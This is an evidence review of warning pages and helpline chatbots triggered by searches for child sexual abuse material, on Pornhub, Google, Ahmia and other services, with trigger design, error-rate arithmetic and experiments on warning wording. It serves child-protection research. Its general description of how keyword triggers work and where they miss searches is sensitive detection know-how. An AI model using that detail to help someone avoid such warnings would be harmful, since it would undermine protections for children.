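# Chatbots and warnings that intervene when people look for harmful material, and the evidence for them

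## What these interventions are and how their effects are counted

When someone searches for illegal or harmful material, some online services block the results, show a warning and offer a link to confidential help. A few add a chatbot. Much of the research on these interventions concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, videos or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Google and Microsoft's Bing began showing warnings about it in 2013, and pornography sites, social networks, cloud storage companies and AI developers have since followed.

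Warnings are used partly because police cannot investigate every report of CSAM. The CyberTipline, the American clearing house for these reports, received over 20 million in 2024, a figure that includes duplicates and false alarms and misses material hidden by encryption (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*). Taking down an image also does little to stop a person from looking for others, whereas a warning reaches that person during the search.

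### From the search to the helpline

The British version of the pornography site Pornhub has used a warning page and a chatbot together since March 2022, and *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) describes how they work. When a user types a search, software compares the words with a list of banned terms that Aylo, the site's owner, maintains. A match sets off the intervention. The trigger is the rule, word list or classifier that makes this decision. Instead of videos, the user sees a static page explaining that Aylo has banned the term because of its association with sexual images of children. A chat window also opens in the corner. The user can ignore it, press one of its buttons, type a message, or close the page and search for something else. The chatbot's replies direct the user towards Stop It Now, a confidential service where trained advisers take calls, emails and live chats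 and a website offers self-help modules. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity, runs Stop It Now and wrote the chatbot's lines.

Other services use different triggers and warnings. Google puts its warning above a page of filtered results. Mega, a cloud storage company, encrypts its customers' files and cannot see them, so it relies on the public to report links to CSAM. It then disables the account behind the link and shows a warning to anyone who tries to open it (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026, *Trigger for change*). The two usual triggers for a warning are search terms and blocked addresses, according to *How to implement online warnings* (Hunn, Watters and colleagues, 2023). In principle, a browser maker, an internet provider or a company that translates web addresses into machine-readable numbers could also show a warning, but Hunn and colleagues examined only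 whether this is technically possible, not its cost or effectiveness.

A fixed warning shows everyone the same sentences. A scripted chatbot picks from replies that people wrote in advance, so it answers poorly when someone types a message the writers didn't foresee. The Pornhub chatbot is scripted. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) report in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that its makers wanted to minimise the risk of inappropriate responses, and that about 80 per cent of the people who used it pressed buttons instead of typing. A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose its replies during the conversation, so it can respond to almost anything, but it can also produce sentences that no clinician has checked. In May 2026 the Lucy Faithfull Foundation was still developing one with two Swedish universities, based on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws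 out a person's own reasons for changing. General-purpose AI assistants that refuse a request and suggest a helpline are also generative chatbots.

### Who uses them, and who has studied them

Companies are often reluctant to publish when and how they show warnings, so most of what outsiders know comes from charities and academics. *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (Insoll, Scanlan and colleagues, 2025) mapped current practice for the Finnish organisation Protect Children and found that it was uneven and that gaps in the research persisted. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) draws on that mapping to report that search engines, social media, file-sharing services and media providers are among those using warnings, and adds that most platforms have published no evaluation of theirs.

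The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's Project Intercept, which helps companies write and place warnings, approached 50 companies in 11 sectors during 2024 and 2025 and ended with 22 active warnings. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*, a press release from the project's funder, lists OpenAI, Meta, TikTok, Mega, Stability AI, the internet provider BT, Bing, Google, Aylo and OnlyFans among the companies that have deployed these warnings. British regulation requires only large search services to show warnings.

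Published studies cover much less ground. In *A Review of Digital Interventions as Secondary Prevention Measures* (2024), Price, McKillop and colleagues looked for every digital intervention in use that aims to stop online child sexual abuse before it happens or in its early stages. Of more than 1,100 articles, chapters and reports, they kept six. Price describes them in *How pop-up warnings and chatbots could disrupt online child sex abusers*, an article republished from the news site The Conversation by Price's university, the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. Three sources covered pop-up warnings, one covered a chatbot, one covered both together and one covered an online media campaign that included warnings. Most of the examples involved searches on pornography sites. The review predates the large 2026 studies of Google and of the dark web, so its count is out of date, but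 it gives a fair idea of how little anyone had measured after a decade of use. Price and colleagues concluded that warnings and chatbots can deter people who are at risk of offending or in the early stages of it, more so when the messages follow the principles of situational crime prevention.

### Two aims and the ideas behind them

Situational crime prevention is a school of criminology that asks why someone commits an offence at a given time and place, whereas older approaches asked what was wrong with the offender. Its adherents try to change the setting so that the offence takes more effort, looks riskier and is harder to excuse. In *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues use the growth of the market to support applying this approach to CSAM. In 1980 the best-selling magazine of such material in the United States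 sold an estimated 800 copies, and by 2000 a single internet company had more than 250,000 registered customers. They argue that a rise in paedophilia cannot plausibly explain that growth, but that cheap, immediate and apparently anonymous access can.

Many people who search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may not be deeply committed to it. Prichard and colleagues describe three groups of CSAM users who do not themselves assault children: people with a paedophilic disorder, people whose viewing is part of a wider pattern of compulsive sexual behaviour, and people who began through impulsive risk-taking. Deterrence, meaning stopping or reducing searches, is most likely to work on people who are acting on impulse or have only just begun. A blocked page adds effort, a statement that the material is illegal adds perceived risk, and a sentence about harm to children removes the excuse that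 looking hurts nobody. Umbach and colleagues reach a similar expectation from routine activity theory, which holds that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A warning gives the impression of a guardian, but the impression has to be believable. A threat of tracing therefore carries less weight on the dark web, where users know they are hard to trace.

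Efforts to encourage help-seeking, meaning contact with a helpline, live chat, website or self-help programme, assume a different kind of user, one who already wants to stop and has told no one. Shame, stigma, fear of the police and a lack of competent services keep such people away, so these efforts make the first step small by offering a free, anonymous service one click from the search. Most warnings pursue both aims in a few lines. After research with arrested offenders, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation settled on four points: viewing the material is a crime, it harms children, it has consequences for the viewer, and help is available. Experiments are needed to test whether threatening consequences makes people less willing to accept help, which is one reason to measure the two aims separately.

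### The ladder of outcomes

An intervention can succeed in several ways, some more directly tied to the warning than others. The table starts with effects a service can count automatically and ends with what everyone involved ultimately wants.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | Number of times the trigger fires | Whether the user wanted CSAM, or read the warning |
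| Search not repeated | Sessions with no further triggering search | Whether the user switched to another service or to other words |
| Link clicked | Clicks on the link to help | Whether the user read anything on arrival |
| Service contacted | Calls, emails and live chats | Whether the contact changed anything |
| Programme completed | Users who finish a self-help course | Whether they would have stopped anyway |
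| Less offending | Users' own reports, or later arrests | Honesty, and offences that nobody detects |
| Fewer children harmed | Rates of abuse in a population | Which of many causes moved the rate |

People do not always go through these steps in order. Some stop searching without clicking the link, and others click it and then search again. Smith and colleagues suspect that some people distrust the link and look up Stop It Now on their own minutes or days later, so link tracking would not count them.

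Most of the data cover the first three steps. Project Intercept's partners showed an estimated 70 million warnings over two years, and 682,730 users clicked through to Stop It Now, about one for every 100 warnings. Smith and colleagues describe most of the others as "simply disrupted", but a count of warnings can't show that, because a user who ignored the page and carried on would be recorded in the same way. They also report that 81 per cent of visits to the self-help site were "engaged", meaning that they lasted more than ten seconds and included at least one page view, which is a low bar for someone who has just opened a page. The counts are much smaller at later steps. In the Pornhub trial, about 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to some 68 identified calls and chats.

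Researchers have mostly measured changes in offending by asking people about their own behaviour. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for CSAM. Among those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That last figure counts people who briefly reflected together with people who made a lasting change, and it relies on people's accounts of their own crimes. Better evidence is hard to collect because the interventions are anonymous. Anonymity makes frightened people willing to click, but it also prevents researchers from linking a click to what that person does a year later.

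### Sessions, rates and study designs

Even the lower rungs need care, because services count in different units. A session is a run of activity that a service ties to one browser or visit. At Google, it is a more or less continuous flow of queries lasting from a few minutes to a day. In the Pornhub data, a tracking cookie defined the session, which ran from a browser's first visit to its last. Those visits could be weeks or months apart, and one person could account for several sessions. "Did not search again in the session" therefore covers a day at most at Google, but possibly months in the Pornhub data.

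The click-through rate is the share of warnings, or of sessions with a warning, in which the user clicks a help link. If someone sees five warnings in one session and clicks once, the rate is 20 per cent per warning and 100 per cent per session. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who studied the dark web search engine Ahmia, counted 386,497 clicks on 3,105,800 warnings, a rate of 12.44 per cent per warning. Umbach and colleagues found clicks in 0.73 per cent of Google sessions. The seventeenfold gap between these rates may not reflect a difference in willingness to seek help, because the denominators, the users and the pages they saw all differ.

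To find out whether a warning caused a change, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A randomised trial assigns people to different versions by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by what they saw. Technology companies call a simple trial like this an A/B test. A honeypot experiment often uses the same method on a fake website, where researchers record who tries to enter. On seven days in autumn 2025, Ahmia's software chose at random among nine messages each time it showed a warning, 162,873 times in all. Ahmia does not track individuals, so someone who searched three times could have seen three different messages. This makes the comparison somewhat less clear but does not favour any one message.

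Often a company changes the warning for everybody on a single date. An interrupted time series then compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after that date. The Ahmia study did this as well, over 70 days on either side of 1 September 2025, with a model of roughly this form:

log odds of a click on day *t* = *a* + *b·t* + *c·D* + *d·(t − T)·D* + an adjustment for the day of the week

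*T* is the date of the change, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after. The term *b* measures any existing trend, *c* the jump at the change, and *d* any change in the trend afterwards. The click-through rate rose from 8.73 per cent before the change to 15.67 per cent after it. The estimated jump was an odds ratio of 2.01, meaning that the odds of a click doubled.

The weakness of the design is that *c* also includes the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. Ahmia had also simplified the page, replacing several stacked panels with a single message. The randomised days help estimate how much that mattered. On those days, people clicked on 12.17 per cent of warnings that carried a neutral message with no persuasive content. This was well above the old rate, so roughly half of the rise may have come from the layout.

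The same model gave a different result for searches. The share of Ahmia searches that set off a warning did not clearly change at launch (odds ratio 0.92, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), though the interval is compatible with anything from a 25 per cent fall in the odds to a 13 per cent rise. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier measures had already driven away many of the people a warning could deter, since searches for CSAM on Ahmia fell by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

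## Deciding which searches set off a warning

A trigger is based on the words of a search, without access to the person's reason for typing them. Some triggers use a word list. Others use a classifier, which is a program that has learned from examples to sort text into categories. The choice of trigger determines who gets a warning by mistake and which searches for CSAM don't set one off.

### Three triggers

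The Internet Watch Foundation (2022), the British charity that developed the chatbot with Stop It Now, reported that Aylo's list for Pornhub had more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages, plus millions of blocked combinations. A Pornhub spokesperson said that the list "casts a wide net". In the chatbot's first 30 days, 173,904 searches set it off, but Scanlan and colleagues found that only 0.05 to 0.12 per cent of daily British searches on the site matched a banned term. Many of the most common matches were ordinary words for children, which they considered unambiguous on a pornography site, but they described other terms as more ambiguous.

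The dark web search engine Ahmia bans only 1,281 terms, yet 15.84 per cent of its searches set off a warning. Its operators took the terms from existing detection lists and from patterns in their users' searches. They included general sexual words because, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues explain, broad sexual searches on Ahmia are strongly associated with attempts to find CSAM.

Google relies mainly on a classifier that detects searches combining a sexual element with a reference to a child, and it uses keyword lists to catch more. Neither element is enough by itself because people use Google to look for everything. A word for a child is weak evidence on Google but much stronger evidence on Pornhub. Ahmia bans the word "porn", which is unremarkable in a Pornhub search. A company that copied another service's list without adjusting it would therefore get different results.

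Companies seldom publish their rules. High, in *Facebook’s Search Interventions*, notes that Meta declined to give the US Senate details of how its search warnings work, so as not to help people evade them. Researchers have been more open. Latapy, Magnien and Fournier (2012), in *Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System*, described a trigger they built for eDonkey, a network on which people searched for and exchanged files. It flagged a search that met any of these conditions:

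- it contained a code word with no other known use;
- it combined a sexual word with a word for childhood, or with words for parents and children;
- it gave an age under 17 alongside a sexual word or a word for childhood.

They wrote the rules by hand, checked the results, fixed errors and repeated this until the improvements became negligible. They could not train a classifier because nobody had a representative set of searches for it to learn from.

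### Who else sees the warning

Rules like these also flag people who were looking for something else. Latapy and colleagues give the example of a search for a song by the group Destiny's Child, where the band's name contains the childhood word and the song's title contains the sexual one. Time Extension's *Random* (2024), an article on a retro gaming site, reported that searching Facebook's marketplace for "Japanese Mega Drive", a games console, brought up Meta's warning about child sexual abuse.

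People following the news are a larger group. Umbach and colleagues report that Google showed its warning for an average of 20 million searches a month between August 2024 and January 2025. They say this total includes false positives, such as people searching for the name of the crime after seeing a news story, but do not estimate how many. In March 2025, after a former Danish politician was arrested in a CSAM case, four of the five fastest-rising Google searches in Denmark concerned the story. Umbach and colleagues think this probably led to many sessions with a single flagged search. Google was not showing the warning in Denmark, so these people stopped after one search without being prompted. Where a warning does appear, researchers cannot tell from the data whether it deterred someone who stopped after one search or whether that person was only looking up a news story.

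Victims and relatives can also set off a warning. The experts who helped Google redesign its message pointed out that a survivor might be trying to find and report images of themselves, and that others might be seeking help for someone they love. The new version therefore kept links to victim support and reporting services below the offer of help to people worried about their own behaviour. Researchers also set off warnings in their work, as High did by typing 114 offensive words into Facebook.

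Some of the users who correctly trigger a warning are children themselves. In a survey on Ahmia, 45 per cent of the people searching for CSAM were aged 18 to 24, and a substantial number were under 18. A warning that they could lose their job for viewing CSAM has little force for 15-year-olds, who may also be searching for people their own age.

Adults who use ambiguous words are the hardest group to classify. A word for teenagers might refer to a 14-year-old child or a 19-year-old performer. In the Pornhub chatbot's logs, one user wrote that the search had been an accident, and another angrily insisted they had done nothing wrong. Neither statement can be checked, and people who were looking for CSAM have a reason to deny it.

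### Why rare searches produce many mistaken warnings

Even an accurate trigger can produce mistaken warnings about half the time if the searches it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose people make 1,000,000 searches on a service and 1,000 of them are for CSAM. A trigger that catches 99 per cent of those produces 990 correct warnings. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,000 searches, it produces 999 mistaken warnings, so slightly more than half of all warnings appear to people who were looking for something else.

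In general, the share of warnings that are correct is

*s·p* / (*s·p* + *f·(1 − p)*)

where *p* is the proportion of searches that are truly for CSAM (the base rate), *s* is the proportion of those that the trigger catches, and *f* is the proportion of all other searches that it wrongly flags.

The base rate is much higher on Ahmia. If its list had the same error rates as in the example, a trigger rate of 15.84 per cent would mean that about 159,200 searches in every million were for CSAM, and 99.5 per cent of warnings would be correct. Those error rates are probably too low for a list containing general sexual words. But even if the list wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other searches, 50 times the rate in the example, 72 per cent of warnings would be correct.

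| Per million searches | Truly for CSAM | Correct warnings | Mistaken warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 0.1% of other searches flagged | 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Ahmia, assuming 0.1% | 159,200 | 157,600 | 800 | 99.5% |
| Ahmia, assuming 5% | 115,300 | 114,200 | 44,200 | 72% |
| eDonkey, estimated from expert ratings | 2,500 | 1,907 | 27 | 98.6% |

The eDonkey figures come from an unusually careful test, in which Latapy and colleagues asked 21 specialists, mostly from police forces and child protection organisations, to judge 3,000 searches from 2007. The specialists rejected 15 of the 1,000 flagged searches that contained more than one word. The researchers counted flagged searches for a single code word as correct, and estimated that 1.4 per cent of all flagged searches had been flagged by mistake, even though only about one search in 400 on the network was for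 CSAM.

The trigger did so well because it hardly ever flagged an innocent search. The published figures imply a rate of about 27 in a million, some 37 times lower than the 0.1 per cent in the example. In exchange, it missed at least a quarter of the searches it was meant to find. The specialists judged each search by its text, with the searches before and after it for context, so a journalist's search would have counted as a correct match if it used the same words as an offender's.

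Only 0.05 to 0.12 per cent of searches on Pornhub trigger a warning, so if 0.1 per cent of searches were flagged by mistake, those errors could account for nearly every warning. The true error rate must be lower than that on most days, but nobody outside the company can tell how much lower without a sample of flagged searches that experts have checked.

### Matching the tone to the trigger

The more often a warning appears to people who were not looking for CSAM, the more its wording should avoid accusing the reader. If half the people who see it were not looking for CSAM, a sentence saying that they were is false for half its readers. The warning can instead say that such material is illegal and harms children, which is true whatever the reader was searching for, and offer confidential help to anyone worried about their own behaviour or someone else's.

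People who searched for a Mega Drive, a games console, saw a warning that began cautiously with "We think that your search might be associated with child sexual abuse" but went on to mention imprisonment. Ahmia's neutral message offers a programme to help "you stop viewing sexual images of children", which assumes that the reader views them. That is a reasonable guess on Ahmia, but on Google it would accuse people who were reading about a trial. The Pornhub warning tells users that they have tried to search for potentially abusive and illegal imagery, and the word "potentially" is appropriate because the list of search terms is so broad. An online summary of the evaluation by Scanlan and colleagues describes the chatbot as warning users about "their illegal behaviour", but a match with an ambiguous term can't establish that a user did anything illegal.

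This argument is based on arithmetic, and a milder warning could deter fewer of the people who really were looking for CSAM. Dividing the list could limit that loss, with a firmer message for code words that have no innocent use and a softer one for everything else. Mistakes can also do harm, since some people who called Stop It Now after a single warning were afraid they would go to jail.

The risk of flagging a search by mistake also affects what the user should be able to do next. Google filters the results but leaves news and educational pages, so a person following a court case can still read about it, while someone looking for images finds none. In one warning, Meta told users that a search might lead to CSAM but offered a button to "see results anyway", and senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about it in January 2024. The button makes sense for a shopper flagged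 by mistake, but it defeats the purpose of the warning when the search was flagged correctly. Meta also treats accounts that often search for inappropriate content as suspicious, according to its answers to the Senate. Wrongly marking an account could do more damage than showing an unnecessary link to a helpline, so a match that justifies a warning may not justify marking the account.

### Missed searches and other languages

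Missed searches are harder to count than mistaken warnings because they leave no record of a warning to check. Latapy and colleagues looked for them among searches made from the same internet address within two hours of a flagged search. Their specialists judged 754 of 1,000 such searches to be for CSAM, and the trigger had missed 185 of the 754, or 24.5 per cent. The real share of missed searches is probably higher, because someone who has used one known term is more likely than others to use another. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that Google's classifier also misses some searches, and the people who make them never see the warning.

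Keyword lists need regular upkeep. Hunn and colleagues conclude from earlier research that keywords reliably indicate CSAM when someone regularly monitors and updates them. The Internet Watch Foundation updates its keyword list every month. Scanlan and colleagues suggest looking for new terms in the titles of videos on pornography sites as well as in searches.

Searches in languages other than English can be much less likely to set off a warning. High chose 57 words that she judged to break Facebook's rules, on subjects including violence, drugs, sex and self-harm, and searched for each in English and Spanish. The English words set off a warning 49.1 per cent of the time and the Spanish ones 21.1 per cent. Every English word about suicide, self-injury or eating disorders produced a warning, compared with 42.8 per cent of the Spanish equivalents. "Kill" brought up an offer of help but "matar"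 did not, so two people in the same country could search for the same thing and only one be offered help. The test was small, used only single words and took place before Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025. It covered harmful searches in general, so it does not measure how well Facebook detects searches for CSAM.

A service that recognises a search in another language also needs a warning to show and somewhere to send the user. Umbach and colleagues analysed 371,673 sessions from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland in which Google's classifier had flagged a search. Google filtered the results but showed no warning. Pornhub blocks searches for CSAM worldwide, but its chatbot worked only in Britain until August 2025. That month, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Our pioneering chatbot launches on Pornhub in Flanders* (2025) announced a Dutch version, the first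 in a language other than English.

### Addresses, images and other places to intervene

The other usual trigger is an attempt to visit a blocked address. Services rely on lists of pages known to contain CSAM, which police forces and charities keep. Since 2010, Australian law has required the country's largest internet providers to block the addresses on Interpol's list of the most severe material, as Hunn and colleagues describe. A customer who tries to visit one sees a "stop page" with the reasons for the block and contact details.

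Image matching checks the file itself. Software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already confirmed as CSAM. A match is much firmer evidence about the content than a search term, but the method cannot detect an image that nobody has catalogued. A match also does not show what the person intended, since someone can follow a link without knowing where it leads.

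Hunn and colleagues distinguish outbound warnings, which appear before the request leaves the user's device, from inbound warnings, which appear on the way back, before or instead of the results. Besides browsers and internet providers, an operating system could check words as the user types them. An employer could route its staff's traffic through a proxy server, a computer between them and the internet, and check searches and addresses there. On the dark web, where several layers of encryption make it hard to insert a message, the user's operating system might still display one.

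Each option involves monitoring many people who are doing nothing wrong. Apple announced in August 2021 that it would scan customers' photos for CSAM, including on their phones, but apparently dropped the plan after objections about privacy. Hunn and colleagues also note that few suitable products exist for private households, and that voluntary software will reach only people who agree to install it.

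They recommend combining several measures so that another may still work if one fails. The benefit depends on how different the measures are. Two triggers that each miss a quarter of CSAM searches would together miss only about 6 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but two that used the same keyword list would miss the same searches. Combining triggers can also increase the number of mistaken warnings. If two triggers each wrongly flagged a different 0.1 per cent of innocent searches, the 999 mistaken warnings in the earlier example would become 1,998.

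## What experiments show about the wording of warnings

A warning shown after a search has only a few sentences to stop the user or persuade them to accept help. Researchers have tested different wordings on fake pornography sites, where they counted how many people turned back, and on the dark web search engine Ahmia, where they counted how many people clicked a link offering help. The same wording can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

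### Turning people back from a fake website

Jeremy Prichard, a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania, has led three honeypot experiments with young men. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest. A commercial agency built GetFit, a working fitness site with articles on muscle development, sport and diet, and social media advertising drew Australian men aged 18 to 30 to it. The researchers placed a fake advertisement for a pornography site called Just Barely Legal among the real ones on GetFit. Between November 2017 and April 2019, 419 people clicked on the fake advertisement.

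Software then assigned these people to groups at random. It sent 100 of them straight to the fake site's entrance page and showed the rest one of four full-screen warnings, which let them leave or continue to the same page. The entrance page had an "enter" button and an "exit" button, and the researchers recorded who pressed "enter". Those who did waited five seconds and saw a notice about routine maintenance, so the site needed no content.

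Each warning began by stating that the women on the site were just above the legal age but might look younger. The next sentence varied, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime prevention programmes:

- police may obtain IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) to track users;
- viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest;
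- health professionals believe the material may cause users to become aroused by children;
- health professionals believe the people shown may suffer long-term distress.

Without a warning, 73 per cent of people tried to enter. After the sentence about illegality, 48 per cent did, and after the one about police tracking, about 50 per cent did. The illegality text roughly doubled the share who turned back, from 27 to about 52 per cent. The odds of turning back rose from 0.37 (27 to 73) to about 1.08 (52 to 48), so the odds ratio is about 3 even though the share only doubled.

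The two texts about harm had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. This doesn't establish that harm is a weaker argument than the law. Of the people who saw the least effective of the four warnings, 38 per cent turned back, 14 points fewer than with the illegality text, and in groups this small that gap could also be due to chance.

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) reused GetFit to advertise a fake site called Swap My Babe, which offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. From August 2019 to March 2020, 528 people, or 1.8 per cent of GetFit's visitors, clicked on the advertisement. The warning stated that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18, and carried the endorsement of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator. One group saw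 only the text, and another saw it with a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested.

Sixty per cent of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent of those who saw the text and 38 per cent of those who saw the text with the animation. The researchers had expected the animation to help, but the difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). They suggest that the version without animation already had people's attention. They had based its design on decades of research on labels for machinery, poisons and medicines, which supports short, explicit and believable text from a credible source, with a warning symbol and a signal word.

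A service could easily overstate a warning's success by counting only the people who leave when they see it. Of the 177 people who saw the text-only warning, 79 (45 per cent) left at that point. But 40 per cent of the people who saw no warning also gave up before entering, so some of those 79 would probably have left a moment later anyway. Among people who continued past the warning, 78 per cent pressed "enter", compared with 64 per cent of those who reached the entrance page without seeing one, because the warning had already removed many of the hesitant people. Overall, the warning reduced attempts to enter by 17 percentage points, much less than the 45 per cent who left at the warning.

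Both of these experiments tested threats and harms. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, also tested an offer of help. They randomly assigned 474 men aged 18 to 30, who had tried to reach another "barely legal" site, to see a warning or no warning. About three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one. The table includes a rate for each group, calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

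| Experiment | Warning | People | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2017–2019 | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Police may track users | 81 | About 50% |
| | May be illegal | 99 | 48% |
| | Harm to viewers, or to the people shown | 74 and 65 | Up to 62% |
| Image-sharing site, 2019–2020 | None | 102 | 60% |
| | Sharing images of under-18s is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| | The same, with animation | 249 | 38% |
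| "Barely legal" site, published 2024 | None | 100 | About 75% |
| | Deterrent, with a picture | 117 | 35% |
| | Therapeutic | 120 | About 40% |
| | Therapeutic, with a picture | 137 | 47% |

An offer of therapy therefore turned many people back without threatening them. It is less certain that such an offer works as well as a threat. In the fairest comparison, between the two warnings with pictures, the deterrent text did better by 12 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Adding a picture to the therapeutic text did not help.

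None of the three experiments included a group that saw a full-screen page with no persuasive message. The warnings required an extra click that the comparison groups did not have to make, so some of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the wording.

### Why the researchers used legal material

Prichard's team used legal pornography as a stand-in for CSAM for "legal and ethical reasons", according to CrimeSolutions. A convincing advertisement for CSAM would have invited people to attempt a serious crime, and the researchers would have held the IP addresses of everyone who did. They chose "barely legal" pornography because earlier research suggested it can be a pathway to CSAM. They bought non-pornographic pictures of models certified to be adults. The participants did not know they were in a study, and the researchers collected only their IP addresses and what they clicked.

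This choice makes it harder to apply the results to people searching for CSAM. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for legal pornography may be surprised to read that it could lead to arrest, but someone who types a code word for CSAM already knows that the material is illegal and learns nothing new from the same warning. That person also has much more to lose if the threat is real, so the effect on CSAM seekers could be smaller or larger than in the experiments.

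The participants also came across an advertisement while reading a fitness site, rather than searching for anything. They are therefore a reasonable model for the impulsive beginners whom situational crime prevention is meant to reach, but a poor one for people with an established habit.

In the image-sharing experiment, the site asked for pictures of women, but the warning concerned people who look under 18. Prichard and colleagues think that some visitors were only curious and had no image to upload, and that the warning made them worry about what the site contained. They count this as a benefit because those visitors also avoided a site where they might later have shared an image. But this means the 17-point difference measures visits avoided, and nobody knows how many uploads that would have prevented.

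CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", its term for programmes likely to achieve their intended outcomes. It based the rating on only one warning from each of the first two experiments, the illegality text and the text-only message about sharing. The rating goes further than the evidence supports. There is good evidence that a warning can turn young men away from a dubious site, but the programme's stated goal is to deter people from accessing CSAM, which neither experiment observed.

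### Nine texts on a dark web search engine

Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested warnings directly on people who had searched Ahmia for terms associated with CSAM. Users made 19.6 million searches during the 140-day study. Halfway through, Ahmia introduced a new warning page that showed one of nine texts, all linking to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme.

The nine new texts followed a ten-day cycle. Each text was the only one shown on one of the days, and on the remaining day the software picked one of the nine at random for each warning. The cycle ran seven times in 70 days, so each text, and the random day, fell once on every day of the week. Eight of the texts covered four themes, each with a negative framing that stressed what the reader risks or causes by continuing and a positive framing that stressed what they gain by getting help. The ninth text was neutral and only described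 the programme.

| Theme | Negative version | Positive version | Clicks compared with other themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Searching and viewing add to the harm to children | Getting help is one way to stop the cycle of harm | Most |
| Legality | You risk arrest and may lose your relationships, job or freedom | Help may reduce the risk of arrest and let you keep them | Middle |
| Control | Don't dwell on the barriers to getting help | Anonymous help is easier to get than you think | Middle |
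| Distress | Searching is likely to cause you shame, guilt and anxiety | Help can take those feelings away | Fewest |

On the random days, all eight persuasive texts drew more clicks than the neutral one, with odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76. The neutral text's click rate was 12.17 per cent, so these ratios imply about 13 clicks per 100 warnings for the weakest persuasive text and 20 for the strongest. The strongest was the negative harm text, whose key sentence was "Searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to that harm."

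Each text appeared about 18,000 times on the random days, so the confidence interval for the best one is narrow, from 1.66 to 1.86. It is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated every warning as a separate observation, even though one person could search ten times and click more than once. An analysis of the whole campaign, which allowed for correlation between neighbouring days, gave the same text a value of 1.60, with an interval from 1.34 to 1.90. It ranked the themes in the same order, so the harm texts' lead is unlikely to be an accident of the random days.

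The comparison with the neutral text has a different weakness, because all eight persuasive texts ended with an invitation to take the first step towards changing one's behaviour and the neutral text did not. The neutral text's lower rate may therefore be partly due to the missing invitation. Comparisons among the eight persuasive texts don't have this problem.

Layout matters too, since even the neutral text drew more clicks than the old page, although it promised much less. The old page described ReDirection as secure, anonymous and free, and said users would learn to take control of their thoughts and behaviour. The most likely explanation is that the old page offered too many choices: an invitation to a questionnaire, links to two versions of ReDirection and a link to a directory of more than 30 other services. The new page put ReDirection first and gave it more space.

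Framing made little difference. The negative versions seemed to do slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Research on health messages had suggested that the positive versions would do better, because people respond well to gains when an action feels safe. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that asking for help with this problem may not feel safe, since it involves stigma and fear of exposure, and that people facing a risky choice may respond at least as much to losses. The test of framing was also rather weak for some themes, because negative messages such as "Don't dwell on the barriers" were barely threatening.

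### No visible change in searching

More clicks did not come with fewer searches for CSAM. The share of searches that set off a warning showed no clear change at launch and did not depend on which text was showing. On days with the other texts, the odds that a search would set off a warning were 0.94 to 1.05 times the odds on days with the neutral text.

This is weak evidence that wording has no effect on searching, because the researchers could only compare daily totals. A text could change what some people do without noticeably changing the total, since a person who stopped after one warning would remove only a few searches, while someone who kept trying new search terms would add dozens. A person warned on Monday might also stay away on Tuesday, when a different text was on display, and the drop in searches would be attributed to Tuesday's text.

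Ahmia's longer record looks more encouraging. Nurmi and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, found that searches for CSAM fell by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024 while total searches on the site doubled. As a share of all searches, CSAM therefore fell by nearly four fifths. Ahmia was filtering results, blocking sexual searches and showing warnings during those years, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed. Users who found nothing could also move to other search engines on the same network, where CSAM was easy to find, so searches on Ahmia could have fallen even if the warnings persuaded nobody.

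### What people say would work

The warning themes that did best on Ahmia are not the ones people choose when researchers ask them. Ó Ciardha, Gaye Ildeniz and Ben Ruisch asked four samples of people to rank warning texts. Their slides appear in a symposium by Babchishin, Quinten and colleagues (2025), *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending*. Two samples, of 878 and 1,038 people, came from the general population. The other two, of 551 and 1,556, included only people who had disclosed illegal or borderline behaviour or interests, such as continuing to chat with someone they were sexually interested in despite suspecting the person was underage.

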